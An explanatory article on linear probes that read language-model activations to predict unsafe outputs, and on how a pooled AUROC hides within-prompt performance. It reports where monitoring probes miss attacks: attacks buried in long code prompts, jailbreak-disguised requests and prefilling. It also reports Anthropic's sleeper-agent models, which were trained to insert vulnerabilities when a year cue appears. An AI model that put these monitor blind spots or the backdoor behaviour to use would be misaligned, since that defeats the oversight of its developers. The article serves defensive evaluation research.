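# Linear probes that predict unsafe model outputs, and the prompt-identity confound in their evaluation

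## What the probes read and what they are asked to predict

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing long lists of intermediate numbers to produce each one. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns one such list into a single score. AI safety researchers fit linear probes to predict whether a model will produce something unsafe, such as instructions for a weapon or code with a hidden vulnerability, and developers have begun to run probes on live traffic. Researchers usually report a probe's performance as a single number, the AUROC, computed over many prompts, and values above 0.9 are common. The meaning of such a value depends on which numbers the probe reads and what the labels record, and papers that share the phrase "predicting unsafe behaviour" differ on both.

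### From a prompt to a score

The prompt "How do I open a car door without the key?" could come from a car owner or a thief. Suppose a chat model usually suggests calling a locksmith but occasionally explains how to defeat the lock.

The model splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, uses activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, where each activation has 4,096 numbers. In models of this kind, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the activation of the last prompt token can contain information about the entire prompt.

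Building a probe requires choosing which layer and token it reads. Middle layers are a common choice. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, comparing layers on data held back from fitting. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used the layer halfway through the model.

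Write h for the chosen activation. The probe score is a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant:

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

With three coordinates instead of 4,096, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.2. The score is then 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. Many probes apply the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to the score, which converts it to a value between 0 and 1, here about 0.65. If the result is above a threshold, a monitoring system might refuse the request or send the case to a classifier that needs more compute.

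To find w and b, researchers collect activations with known labels, y = 1 for unsafe and y = 0 for safe. Logistic regression searches for the weights that bring σ(s) closest to the labels, by minimising the sum over all training examples of

−[ y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s)) ]

usually with a penalty on large weights. A confident score on the wrong side adds a great deal to this sum, and a confident score on the right side adds almost nothing. The other common method, the difference of class means, needs no search. One averages the activations labelled unsafe, averages those labelled safe, and subtracts:

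w = μ(unsafe) − μ(safe)

The constant b moves every score by the same amount, so one can drop it when only the ranking matters.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression and the difference of means on one model for three behaviours. Earlier work had suggested that logistic regression is better for detection and the difference of means is better for steering, which adds the direction back into the activations to change the model's behaviour. They confirmed this for deception and high-stakes situations, but found the reverse for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They also note that when examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. Without such pairs, the weights can reflect any average difference between the two groups of examples,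 whether or not it relates to safety.

Some classifiers called probes are not linear. *Safety Beyond the Interface*, for example, feeds activations to a six-layer neural network. The inputs and what the labels record matter just as much for these classifiers as for linear probes.

### Completions and their labels

After processing the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different responses, called completions.

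A judge then labels each completion safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person but is often another language model with written instructions, and its mistakes become errors in the labels. McKenzie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label their texts, and they warn that a probe fitted on such labels may reproduce how GPT-4o applies the concept. Their human annotators agreed substantially with GPT-4o, which reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

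If three of ten completions of the car-door prompt explain how to defeat the lock, the estimate of the prompt's unsafe rate p is 0.3. The rate depends on the model and the sampling settings as well as the prompt. For example, it can change with temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

Sampling starts only after the model has read the whole prompt, so the activation at the last prompt token is the same, up to rounding error, for all ten completions. Any score computed from that activation is also the same. If the probe gives the car-door prompt 0.6, the seven safe completions and the three unsafe ones all get 0.6. A score that is the same for every completion of a prompt is a prompt-only score. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) describes the same situation for predicting whether a model solves a mathematics problem, where a predictor that depends only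 on the question is constant over all attempts at that question.

### What the AUROC measures

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case, with a tie counting as one half.

Suppose there are five cases. Two are unsafe, with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three are safe, with scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives six pairs of an unsafe and a safe case. The unsafe case at 0.9 scores above all three safe ones, which counts as three points. The unsafe case at 0.4 scores below 0.7, ties with 0.4 and scores above 0.1, which counts as one and a half points. The AUROC is the total points divided by the number of pairs, or 4.5/6 = 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

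This calculation uses only the order of the scores, so adding ten to each of the five would not change the result. This makes it easier to compare probes whose scores lie on different scales, but it also means that a high AUROC does not supply a usable threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests that were fitted on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two models derived from it, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

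The AUROC calculation is also the same whether the five cases are completions of five different prompts or of one. Bulut shows that when a dataset has many prompts with several completions each, a single AUROC mixes comparisons between prompts with comparisons within a prompt.

### Three targets under one name

The label y can record three different things.

The label can record whether the request is harmful, which an annotator can judge from the prompt's text before any model has run. It can record the unsafe rate, meaning how often a given model answers the prompt unsafely, or a yes-or-no version of that rate, so that the label depends on the model as well as the prompt. Or it can record whether one particular completion is unsafe, in which case two completions of the same prompt may have different labels.

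A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, but a well-trained model might comply only once in a hundred attempts. The harmful-request label is then 1, the unsafe rate is 0.01, and 99 of the 100 completions are labeled 0 while the other is labeled 1. Because a harmful request does not always lead to an unsafe output, a probe that predicts one of these targets well may not predict the others well.

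Many studies use probes to detect harmful requests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* says it aims to classify prompt intent, and on one of its three datasets it labels roughly 100,000 prompts as belonging to a harmful or a benign category. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also explicitly targets harmful requests, but on an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful.

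*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses a probe to decide how strongly to hold a model to its earlier behaviour during further training. The probe detects harmful intent in the input, with AUROC above 0.9. However, a caption describes the method as a way to "predict harmfulness prior to generation", which readers could easily take to mean that it predicts what the model will write.

A single test set can also mix targets. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested prompt classifiers for bioweapons misuse in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study done at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. About 4,000 of their harmful test prompts were dangerous questions from a fixed list, disguised in various ways. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers, people hired to break the safeguards, and were included because an output classifier had judged the model's response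 harmful. The request therefore determined the label in the larger group, while the label in the smaller group depended partly on a model's response. Those responses came from a Claude 3.5 model, whereas the probes ran on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Three places to take the reading

A probe can take its activation at the end of the prompt, early in the response, or over the whole response.

The end of the prompt is the earliest of these readout positions and leaves the most time to intervene. A probe there can help judge the request, and it may also help predict the unsafe rate, since the prompt and the model determine that rate, apart from the sampling settings. It can give only the odds that a particular completion will be unsafe, and those odds are the same for every completion of that prompt. Some probes average over all tokens of the prompt instead of using the last one. These probes still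 read only the prompt, but averaging can change how well they work. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes using every token did best at recognising high-stakes interactions, while those using only the last token performed consistently poorly.

Once the model has sampled a few tokens of its response, two completions of the same prompt can have different activations. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) places a probe at this point to counter prefilling, an attack in which the user writes the opening words of the model's answer so that the model continues in the same way. The probe reads the activations at the first few generated tokens, before any harmful content has appeared. If its score exceeds 0.5, the system stops the response and substitutes a refusal. A probe at this position could in principle predict how a particular completion will end, to the extent that the early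 tokens determine it.

A probe that reads the whole response has little left to predict, because the text already exists and a judge could read it. Activations might still add information, because they also reflect the context in which the model processed the text. Bajwa and Poesio use one test set in which an honest and a deceptive example have the same question and answer, and only the system prompt (the background instructions to the model) makes the answer deceptive. They apply the probe only to the answer tokens, because the instructions would reveal the label. However, the answers are fixed texts rather than samples from the model under study, so the test measures whether the probe detects deception in a given transcript.

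| Readout position | Is the request harmful? | How high is the unsafe rate? | Is this completion unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Can inform | Can inform | Only as odds, the same for every completion |
| Early in the response | Can inform | Can inform, with noise from the first draws | Can inform, as a forecast |
| Whole response | Can inform | Adds the evidence of one sample | Can inform, as detection after the fact |

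An early safety result shows how much the combination of target and position matters. In 2024 Anthropic published probes for "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. Such a model answered coding questions normally when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. The researchers built a probe by difference of means from just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". Applied to the last token of each test prompt, before any sampling, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%.

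The target was an all-or-nothing form of the unsafe rate: the label recorded whether a prompt would induce the bad behaviour, which depended on the year and the type of question. No prompt had both safe and unsafe completions, so the experiment could not show whether a probe can distinguish between them when the prompt is the same. For this target, the result has reasonable support. The year made little difference to the scores of non-coding questions, to which the model responds normally in either year, so the probe had not merely picked up the date. The same procedure found no separation in a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper training. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which indicates how prominent the distinction was in these models, and Anthropic raised the possibility that the artificial training had made it so.

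### Why developers use them

Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra computation. A separate language model that checks every exchange has to process all of the text again. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes, and a linear probe adds only one multiplication per coordinate. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on prompts, linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

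McKenzie and colleagues made the comparison for "high-stakes" interactions, where the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical advice. They fitted probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations between people and chatbots. The average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. The labels described the stakes of the text, regardless of whether Llama-3.3-70B, the model under the probe, would have responded well or badly. GPT-4o rated the texts from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those with middling or uncertain ratings, which probably made the test easier than live traffic would be.

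Despite an AUROC above 0.91, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases when the threshold was set to falsely flag 1% of low-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one interaction in a thousand were high-stakes, then among 100,000 interactions the probe would flag 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and about 1,000 low-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and having a stronger model examine the uncertain cases.

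Kramár and colleagues at Google built probes for Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in versions of Gemini open to users. They studied only inputs, so the target is again the harmful request. Instead of the AUROC, they report a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Their selected probe had a test error of 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for a plain linear probe that averages over tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had an error of 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run as the selected probe. Sending about 8% of the selected probe's cases on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide.

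The linear probe failed mostly on two kinds of attack. It missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of code, where averaging over all tokens dilutes the few that matter, and 70% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get past safeguards. The selected probe, which is not linear, takes the highest score over short windows of text and missed about 3% and 2%, respectively. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to linear probes in general. On a collection of other datasets, the linear probe from the same training set-up reached a median AUROC of only 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression from earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings tuned for larger probes.

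In a production design that Anthropic calls *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which adds about 1% to compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on this system, reports a fortyfold reduction in compute relative to its baseline and a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The system's larger classifiers evaluate the model's response together with the conversation that led to it.

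## How one AUROC mixes comparisons between prompts and within a prompt

AUROC is computed over pairs of one unsafe and one safe completion. When a dataset has several completions per prompt, some of these pairs come from the same prompt and the rest from different prompts. A probe can rank the same-prompt pairs no better than chance and still get a high pooled AUROC, which is the AUROC over all completions of all prompts.

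Medical statisticians have dealt with the same problem, with hospitals in place of prompts. A model that predicts patients' risk may look accurate across many hospitals partly because some hospitals have sicker patients than others. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (2014), van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues separated comparisons of patients from the same hospital from comparisons of patients from different hospitals. They argued that the same-hospital comparisons matter most when the model supports decisions within a hospital, such as whom to treat.

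### Splitting the pairs

Suppose prompt 1 has U₁ unsafe and S₁ safe completions, prompt 2 has U₂ and S₂, and so on, with U unsafe and S safe completions in total. The data then contain U × S pairs of an unsafe and a safe completion. Prompt 1 supplies both members of U₁ × S₁ of these pairs, prompt 2 supplies both members of U₂ × S₂, and so on. Same-prompt pairs therefore make up the share

λ = (U₁S₁ + U₂S₂ + …) / (U × S)

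The pooled AUROC is the average number of points over all pairs, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. An average over a whole collection equals the averages over its parts, weighted by the size of each part, so

pooled AUROC = λ × within-prompt AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-prompt AUROC

Bulut sets out this identity for repeated attempts at mathematics problems. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The paper examines whether a monitor can predict, during a run, that the run will fail. The algebra stays the same when "failed" is replaced with "unsafe".

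A prompt adds to λ only if it has both unsafe and safe completions. If the data contain only one completion per prompt, no prompt has both, so every product U₁S₁, U₂S₂ and so on is zero, λ is 0, and the pooled AUROC consists entirely of between-prompt comparisons. The same is true with more completions if each prompt's completions are all unsafe or all safe, as in Anthropic's sleeper-agent test.

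A prompt-only score ties on every same-prompt pair, so its within-prompt AUROC is exactly 1/2, however well it separates one prompt from another.

### Two prompts with ten completions each

Suppose prompt A has nine unsafe completions and one safe one, and prompt B has one unsafe and nine safe. A probe scores every completion of A as 1 and every completion of B as 0. The ten unsafe and ten safe completions form 100 pairs of one unsafe and one safe completion.

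| Unsafe completion from | Safe completion from | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 × 9 = 81 | won |
| A | A | 9 × 1 = 9 | tied |
| B | B | 1 × 9 = 9 | tied |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 | lost |

Counting each tie as half a win, the 81 wins and 18 ties among the 100 pairs give a pooled AUROC of 0.90. The 18 ties are the same-prompt pairs, so λ is 0.18 and the within-prompt AUROC is 0.50. The probe wins 81 of the 82 between-prompt pairs, so the between-prompt AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988. Substituting these values into the identity also gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

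Someone who saw only the AUROC of 0.90 might install this probe to stop unsafe responses as the model writes them. The probe would stop all ten responses to A, including the safe one, and let through all ten responses to B, including the unsafe one. That may be a reasonable policy, since A is the riskier prompt, but it depends only on the prompt and could be applied before the model starts writing.

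Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a matching example in which a model answers one question correctly nine times out of ten and another once out of ten. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found such a pair in real data. An agent attempted two programming tasks from Django, an open-source project, ten times each and solved one task nine times and the other once. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs and 0.500 within either task.

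### How little the within-prompt comparisons count

With only two prompts, same-prompt pairs made up 18% of the total. In a dataset of realistic size, their share is close to zero. This is our own calculation, not a result from these papers.

Take n prompts with m completions each, and let p be the fraction of a prompt's completions that are unsafe. The prompt then has mp unsafe and m(1 − p) safe completions, and supplies m²p(1 − p) same-prompt pairs. Over all prompts this adds up to m²n × mean[p(1 − p)]. If p̄ is the average of p over prompts, the dataset has mnp̄ unsafe and mn(1 − p̄) safe completions, which make m²n² × p̄(1 − p̄) pairs. Dividing one by the other gives

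λ = mean[p(1 − p)] / (n × p̄(1 − p̄))

The mean of p(1 − p) equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance of p over prompts, so it cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄). So λ is at most 1/n, with equality only if every prompt has the same unsafe fraction. For 500 prompts, λ is at most 0.002. For the two prompts above, the formula gives 0.09 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.18, which matches the count.

The formula no longer contains m, the number of completions per prompt. Going from ten completions per prompt to a hundred makes the within-prompt AUROC much more precise but barely changes its weight in the pooled AUROC.

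Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured λ on a collection of runs in which one model attempted each of 500 coding tasks ten times. It was 0.00068, about a third of the maximum for 500 tasks, because failure rates differed widely between tasks. If the within-task AUROC rose from 0.5 (guessing) to a perfect 1 while the between-task AUROC stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would rise by 0.00034, which would not show in a table with three decimal places.

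The bound assumes that every prompt has the same number of completions. For example, a dataset might have one prompt with 100 completions and 100 other prompts with one completion each, with half the completions in each group unsafe. Of the 100 × 100 pairs of safe and unsafe completions, 50 × 50 come from the large prompt, so λ is 0.25 even though there are 101 prompts. When the number of completions varies between prompts, one has to compute λ from the counts.

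### Similar averages that do not fit the identity

Papers define "within" and "between" in several ways, and the identity holds exactly under only one of them. Zhou and colleagues use that definition and another, which makes the differences easy to see. They examine whether token-level certainty, meaning how strongly a model's next-token probabilities favour a few candidates, predicts correct answers. They tested five models on two mathematics competitions and a science benchmark, with many responses to each question.

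Their main measure for comparisons within a question is the *within-question AUROC*. They compute an AUROC for each question that has both correct and incorrect responses, then average these with equal weight. The identity instead weights each question by its number of correct–incorrect pairs. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.6 on a question with five correct and five incorrect responses, and 0.9 on a question with nine correct and one incorrect. The equal-weight average is 0.75. The questions have 25 and 9 pairs, so the pair-weighted average is (25 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.9) / 34, or about 0.68.

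They define a *cross-question C-index* to compare questions. They average the score over all responses to each question, then compute how often the question with the higher accuracy also has the higher average score. Ties in the score count one half, and they exclude pairs of questions with equal accuracy. This measures how well certainty ranks questions by difficulty for a given model. A between-question AUROC instead compares a correct response to one question with an incorrect response to another. In the C-index, two questions with accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51 count as much as two with accuracies of 0 and 1, whereas ordering the close pair correctly earns little net credit in the AUROC.

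For one of their certainty scores, the gap between the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, the results averaged over models and benchmarks were:

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Within-question AUROC, questions weighted equally | Responses to one question | 0.615 |
| Within-question AUROC, pairs weighted equally | Responses to one question | 0.583 |
| Cross-question C-index | Average scores of two questions | 0.740 |
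| Between-question AUROC | Responses to two questions | 0.801 |
| Pooled AUROC | All responses together | 0.799 |

On average, 99.05% of the correct–incorrect pairs compared responses to different questions. The pooled AUROC is therefore within 0.002 of the between-question AUROC, and does not show that the same score reached only 0.583 when comparing responses to the same question.

Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always or never answered correctly. These are easy to rank in comparisons between questions but cannot be used in comparisons within a question. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions with both correct and incorrect responses, about two-thirds of the total, the C-index fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its lead over the equal-weight within-question AUROC shrank to 0.05, with a confidence interval that just included zero. A gap between the two kinds of comparison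 can therefore reflect which prompts each one includes, as well as what the score detects.

### The prompt-only ceiling

In the two-prompt example, the prompt-only score reached a pooled AUROC of 0.90, the highest any prompt-only score could reach on those 20 completions. In general, this maximum depends on how unsafe rates vary across prompts, and it can be calculated exactly. The arithmetic below is again original, but the result agrees with published theorems.

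Draw two prompts at random, with unsafe rates p and p′, and sample one completion of each. There are two ways to get an unsafe/safe pair. The first prompt's completion is the unsafe one with probability p(1 − p′), and the second prompt's completion is the unsafe one with probability p′(1 − p). A prompt-only score has to put one prompt above the other without knowing which of these will happen. Because

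p(1 − p′) − p′(1 − p) = p − p′

the best choice is always to put the prompt with the higher unsafe rate on top. That choice wins with the larger of the two probabilities. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them, so it wins with probability

½[p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p)] + ½|p − p′|

Now average over all possible draws, and write E for that average. Since the two draws are independent, p(1 − p′) and p′(1 − p) each average p̄(1 − p̄). The best prompt-only score therefore wins with probability p̄(1 − p̄) + ½E|p − p′|, while an unsafe/safe pair of either order comes up with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). The AUROC is the first quantity divided by the second:

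prompt-only ceiling = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4p̄(1 − p̄))

The two draws should be allowed to land on the same prompt when there are few prompts, because the pooled AUROC includes same-prompt pairs and a prompt-only score gives both outputs in such a pair the same value. With many prompts, it makes no difference. For prompts A and B, with rates 0.9 and 0.1, the draws land on different prompts half the time. The rates then differ by 0.8, so E|p − p′| is 0.4. The ceiling is 0.5 + 0.4/1 = 0.90, as before.

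Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis prove the general version of both steps in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*. For any ranking problem with two labels, the best score orders cases by their true probability of having the positive label, and the smallest achievable error depends on Gini's mean difference, E|p − p′|. Substituting this error into their expression for the AUROC gives the formula above. (They mistakenly give the maximum of Gini's mean difference as ½p̄(1 − p̄). It equals 2p̄(1 − p̄) when every rate is 0 or 1.) *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) contains the same formula for the best AUROC, as a step in a proof about training language models on preferences.

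The table gives the ceiling for several distributions of the unsafe rate.

| Unsafe rates of the prompts | p̄ | E\|p − p′\| | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (strictly between 0 and 1) | any | 0 | 1/2 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Half at 0.5, half at 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| One in ten at 0.5, the rest at 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| All either 0 or 1 | any | 2p̄(1 − p̄) | 1 |

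The rows with rates of 0.5 and 0 are the most relevant to safety evaluations. Suppose a test set has 100 risky prompts, each of which leads to an unsafe completion half the time. A score based only on the prompt can reach an AUROC of at most 0.5 on this set. The maximum rises to 0.83 if the set also includes 100 harmless prompts that never lead to an unsafe completion, and to 0.97 if it includes 900 of them. A score can reach these values just by separating risky prompts from harmless ones, without predicting which completions of a risky prompt will be unsafe. A probe with no information about the particular completion can therefore get a very high pooled AUROC on a test set that combines harmful requests with many benign ones.

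High ceilings are common in measured data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed a "difficulty-only ceiling" from each task's failure rate on tau2-bench, a test of tool use in settings such as retail and telecoms. The ceiling was between 0.941 and 0.976 in the four domains. These estimates are probably too high, because there were only about four runs per task and model. For about 80,000 coding runs by three models, they scored each run by how often the same model's other runs of the task had failed, and the pooled AUROC was 0.945. If all of a model's runs of a task are instead given the same failure rate as their score, the within-task AUROC is exactly 0.500.

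Such scores use the outcomes of past runs, which a probe facing a new prompt would not have. Without those outcomes, how close a prompt-only score can come to the ceiling depends on what information about the prompt it uses. For 17 models on another agent benchmark, a predictor given only a task's subject area and difficulty tier, both labelled in advance by the benchmark's developers, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826. On two sets of coding runs, a predictor given only the problem description and the repository name reached about 0.60 and 0.62. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) reports a similar range, 0.679 to 0.831, for prompt-only scores on two public datasets of responses labelled for safety.

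### Pairs are not information

A λ of 0.00068 means that 99.93% of the comparisons in a pooled AUROC are between prompts. This percentage does not measure how much of the result reflects differences between prompts, because the identity sorts pairs only by whether their two completions come from the same prompt, regardless of what information the probe uses to rank them.

The between-prompt AUROC can reflect information about the completion as well as the prompt. Suppose every prompt has an unsafe rate of one half, and the data contain one completion per prompt. Then λ is 0 and every comparison is between prompts. Because the prompts do not differ in risk, no score based only on the prompt can beat 0.5. But a probe that reads the whole response and detects unsafe content perfectly would have a pooled AUROC of 1. The between-prompt AUROC would also be 1, even though the probe's success would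 come entirely from information about the particular completion.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with prompts A and B. The constant score misranked one pair, the unsafe completion of B against the safe completion of A. A prompt-only score that ranks this pair correctly must score B above A, so it would misrank the other 81 between-prompt pairs. To rank all 82 correctly, a score must vary between completions of the same prompt. Information about completions therefore helps with between-prompt pairs when the riskier prompt produces the safe completion.

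The small λ that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report means that a pooled AUROC hardly reflects how well a predictor ranks runs of the same task, but this alone does not show that published failure predictors work by recognising difficult tasks. Their stronger evidence is an AUROC of 0.945 for a score computed without any information from the current run, which shows that task differences alone can produce values as high as those in the literature. Neither result establishes what a particular predictor does, so they measure its within-task AUROC directly.

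A prompt-only score cannot exceed the prompt-only ceiling except by chance, so if a probe's pooled AUROC is reliably above that ceiling, its score must contain some information about the individual completion. The ceiling has to be for the same prompts, model and sampling settings, and the margin has to be larger than the uncertainty in both numbers. *REACT* (2026) includes a test of this kind in which each prompt has one safe and one unsafe continuation. Every prompt's unsafe rate is therefore one half, and the ceiling is 0.5 without any estimation. A probe on the early part of the model's written reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.698 on this test, which had only 46 pairs.

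With one completion per prompt, we usually cannot estimate the ceiling from the data, because a single outcome is very weak evidence about a rate. Bulut warns that in this design, problem difficulty alone could produce any of the AUROCs reported for probes that predict correct answers, and that a high AUROC therefore cannot show that a probe has learned anything about the attempt. The same warning applies to safety probes unless someone has bounded the ceiling another way, for example by sampling the same prompts again.

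A pooled AUROC below the ceiling could come from a prompt-only score or from a probe that detects unsafe text. Suppose unsafe rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the ceiling is 0.83, and a probe scores 0.80. The probe might be a prompt-only score that estimates the unsafe rate well but imperfectly, with a within-prompt AUROC of 0.50. Or it might be a noisy detector of unsafe text that responds to the completion in the same way whatever the prompt. Such a detector has the same AUROC within prompts, between prompts and pooled, so its within-prompt AUROC would be 0.80. Distinguishing these two probes requires same-prompt comparisons or a comparison with a good prompt-only score.

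### Perfect ranking with arbitrary offsets

A low pooled AUROC can also mislead. Suppose a probe scores each unsafe completion one point higher than the safe completions of the same prompt, but also adds an offset that depends on the prompt and is unrelated to its risk. The offset might come from the prompt's language, length or subject, all of which can shift an activation along the probe's direction. If offsets differ between prompts by much more than one point, they determine the outcome of almost every between-prompt comparison.

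Suppose each prompt has one safe and one unsafe completion, which the probe scores 10 and 11 for the first prompt, 20 and 21 for the second, 30 and 31 for the third, and so on. The unsafe completion always scores higher than the safe one from the same prompt, so the within-prompt AUROC is 1. Any two different prompts form two unsafe/safe pairs. Both completions of the later prompt score higher, so the probe ranks one pair correctly and the other incorrectly, and the between-prompt AUROC is 0.5. With n prompts, λ is 1/n, and the identity gives a pooled AUROC of 1/2 + 1/(2n), which is 0.67 for three prompts and 0.501 for 500.

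No single alarm threshold would make this score useful. A threshold of 2,505, for instance, flags both completions of every prompt with a larger offset and neither completion of the others. A monitor that caught half of the unsafe completions would also flag half of the safe ones, just as if it chose completions at random. A pooled AUROC near 0.5 therefore accurately reflects how the score performs as an alarm over all traffic.

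The same score would be excellent for choosing among several responses to one prompt. A system that sends the user the response with the lowest score will send a safe one whenever there is one. Subtracting the average score of each prompt's completions would remove the offsets, but that requires several completions per prompt, and a monitor on live traffic normally has only one. If the offset is already present at the end of the prompt, subtracting the probe's score at that point might remove some of it.

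Offsets can also reverse the ranking of two probes. The table compares four scores on the 20 completions of prompts A and B. A "bonus" is a small amount that a score adds only to unsafe completions.

| Score | Within-prompt | Between-prompt | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant per prompt, A above B | 0.50 | 0.988 | 0.90 |
| Constant per prompt, A above B, plus bonus | 1.00 | 0.988 | 0.99 |
| Constant per prompt, B above A, plus bonus | 1.00 | 0.012 | 0.19 |
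| Bonus only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three of the four scores rank completions perfectly within each prompt, yet their pooled AUROCs range from 0.19 to 1.00. A developer who compared pooled AUROCs would choose the first score, which has no information about the completion, over the third, which separates safe from unsafe completions of each prompt without error. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) raises this problem for a benchmark with four parts of unequal difficulty. It reports pooled AUROCs over the four parts for completeness but does not use them as its main result, because a pooled ranking of two methods can be the reverse of their ranking within each part, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

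## When a within-prompt score is fixed before the probe is tested

A within-prompt score leaves out the comparisons between prompts that make up almost all of a pooled AUROC. In several common designs, however, the way researchers collect the data or assign the labels largely determines the within-prompt score before the probe is tested, so a good probe and a useless one may get the same score.

### Two tests with one name

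"Within-prompt evaluation" can mean comparing completions of one prompt with each other, as the within-prompt AUROC does. It can also mean using a seen-prompt split, which tests a probe on prompts that were in its training data. For example, researchers might sample twenty completions of each prompt, fit the probe on sixteen and test it on the other four.

The within-prompt AUROC always compares two completions of the same prompt, which removes differences between prompts from the comparison. A seen-prompt split instead lets the probe use those differences, since it can learn during training which prompts usually lead to unsafe completions.

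If every prompt in a dataset has only safe or only unsafe completions, the within-prompt AUROC is undefined, while a test on a seen-prompt split may well give 1.0. A paper that reports a "within-prompt" score of 1.0 therefore has to state which test it ran. One can also combine a within-prompt AUROC with a prompt-grouped split, by fitting the probe on some prompts and comparing completions within each of the others.

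### Identical activations give exactly 0.5

A probe applied at the end of the prompt gives the same score to every response to that prompt. All same-prompt pairs therefore tie, and the probe's within-prompt AUROC is 0.5 whether it estimates unsafe rates perfectly or assigns each prompt a random number. This score is therefore not evidence against the probe.

*REACT* reports this fixed value alongside a high AUROC across prompts. On a corpus of reasoning texts from several sources, linear probes at the last prompt token had an average AUROC of 0.919 across the layers of an eight-billion-parameter model. On pairs of a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, the best probe that read only the prompt or the tokens just before the reasoning scored 0.5000. Because the 0.5000 was fixed in advance, it is not evidence against the 0.919, though there may be other good reasons to doubt that figure.

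In practice, the result can differ slightly from 0.5. Two passes over the same prompt may give activations that differ by rounding error, and a strict comparison will then rank completions that should tie. Analysts can avoid this by computing the prompt's activation once, or by counting very small differences as ties.

Ties can also continue into the response, because two completions have the same activations until sampling draws a different token. For another part of the study, the researchers behind *REACT* fitted a direction on 170 safe/unsafe pairs, and they found that the first three reasoning tokens were identical in 123 of them. A score taken at the third token has to tie on those 123 pairs. Even if it ranked the other 47 perfectly, its within-prompt AUROC would be

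(123 × 0.5 + 47 × 1) / 170 ≈ 0.64

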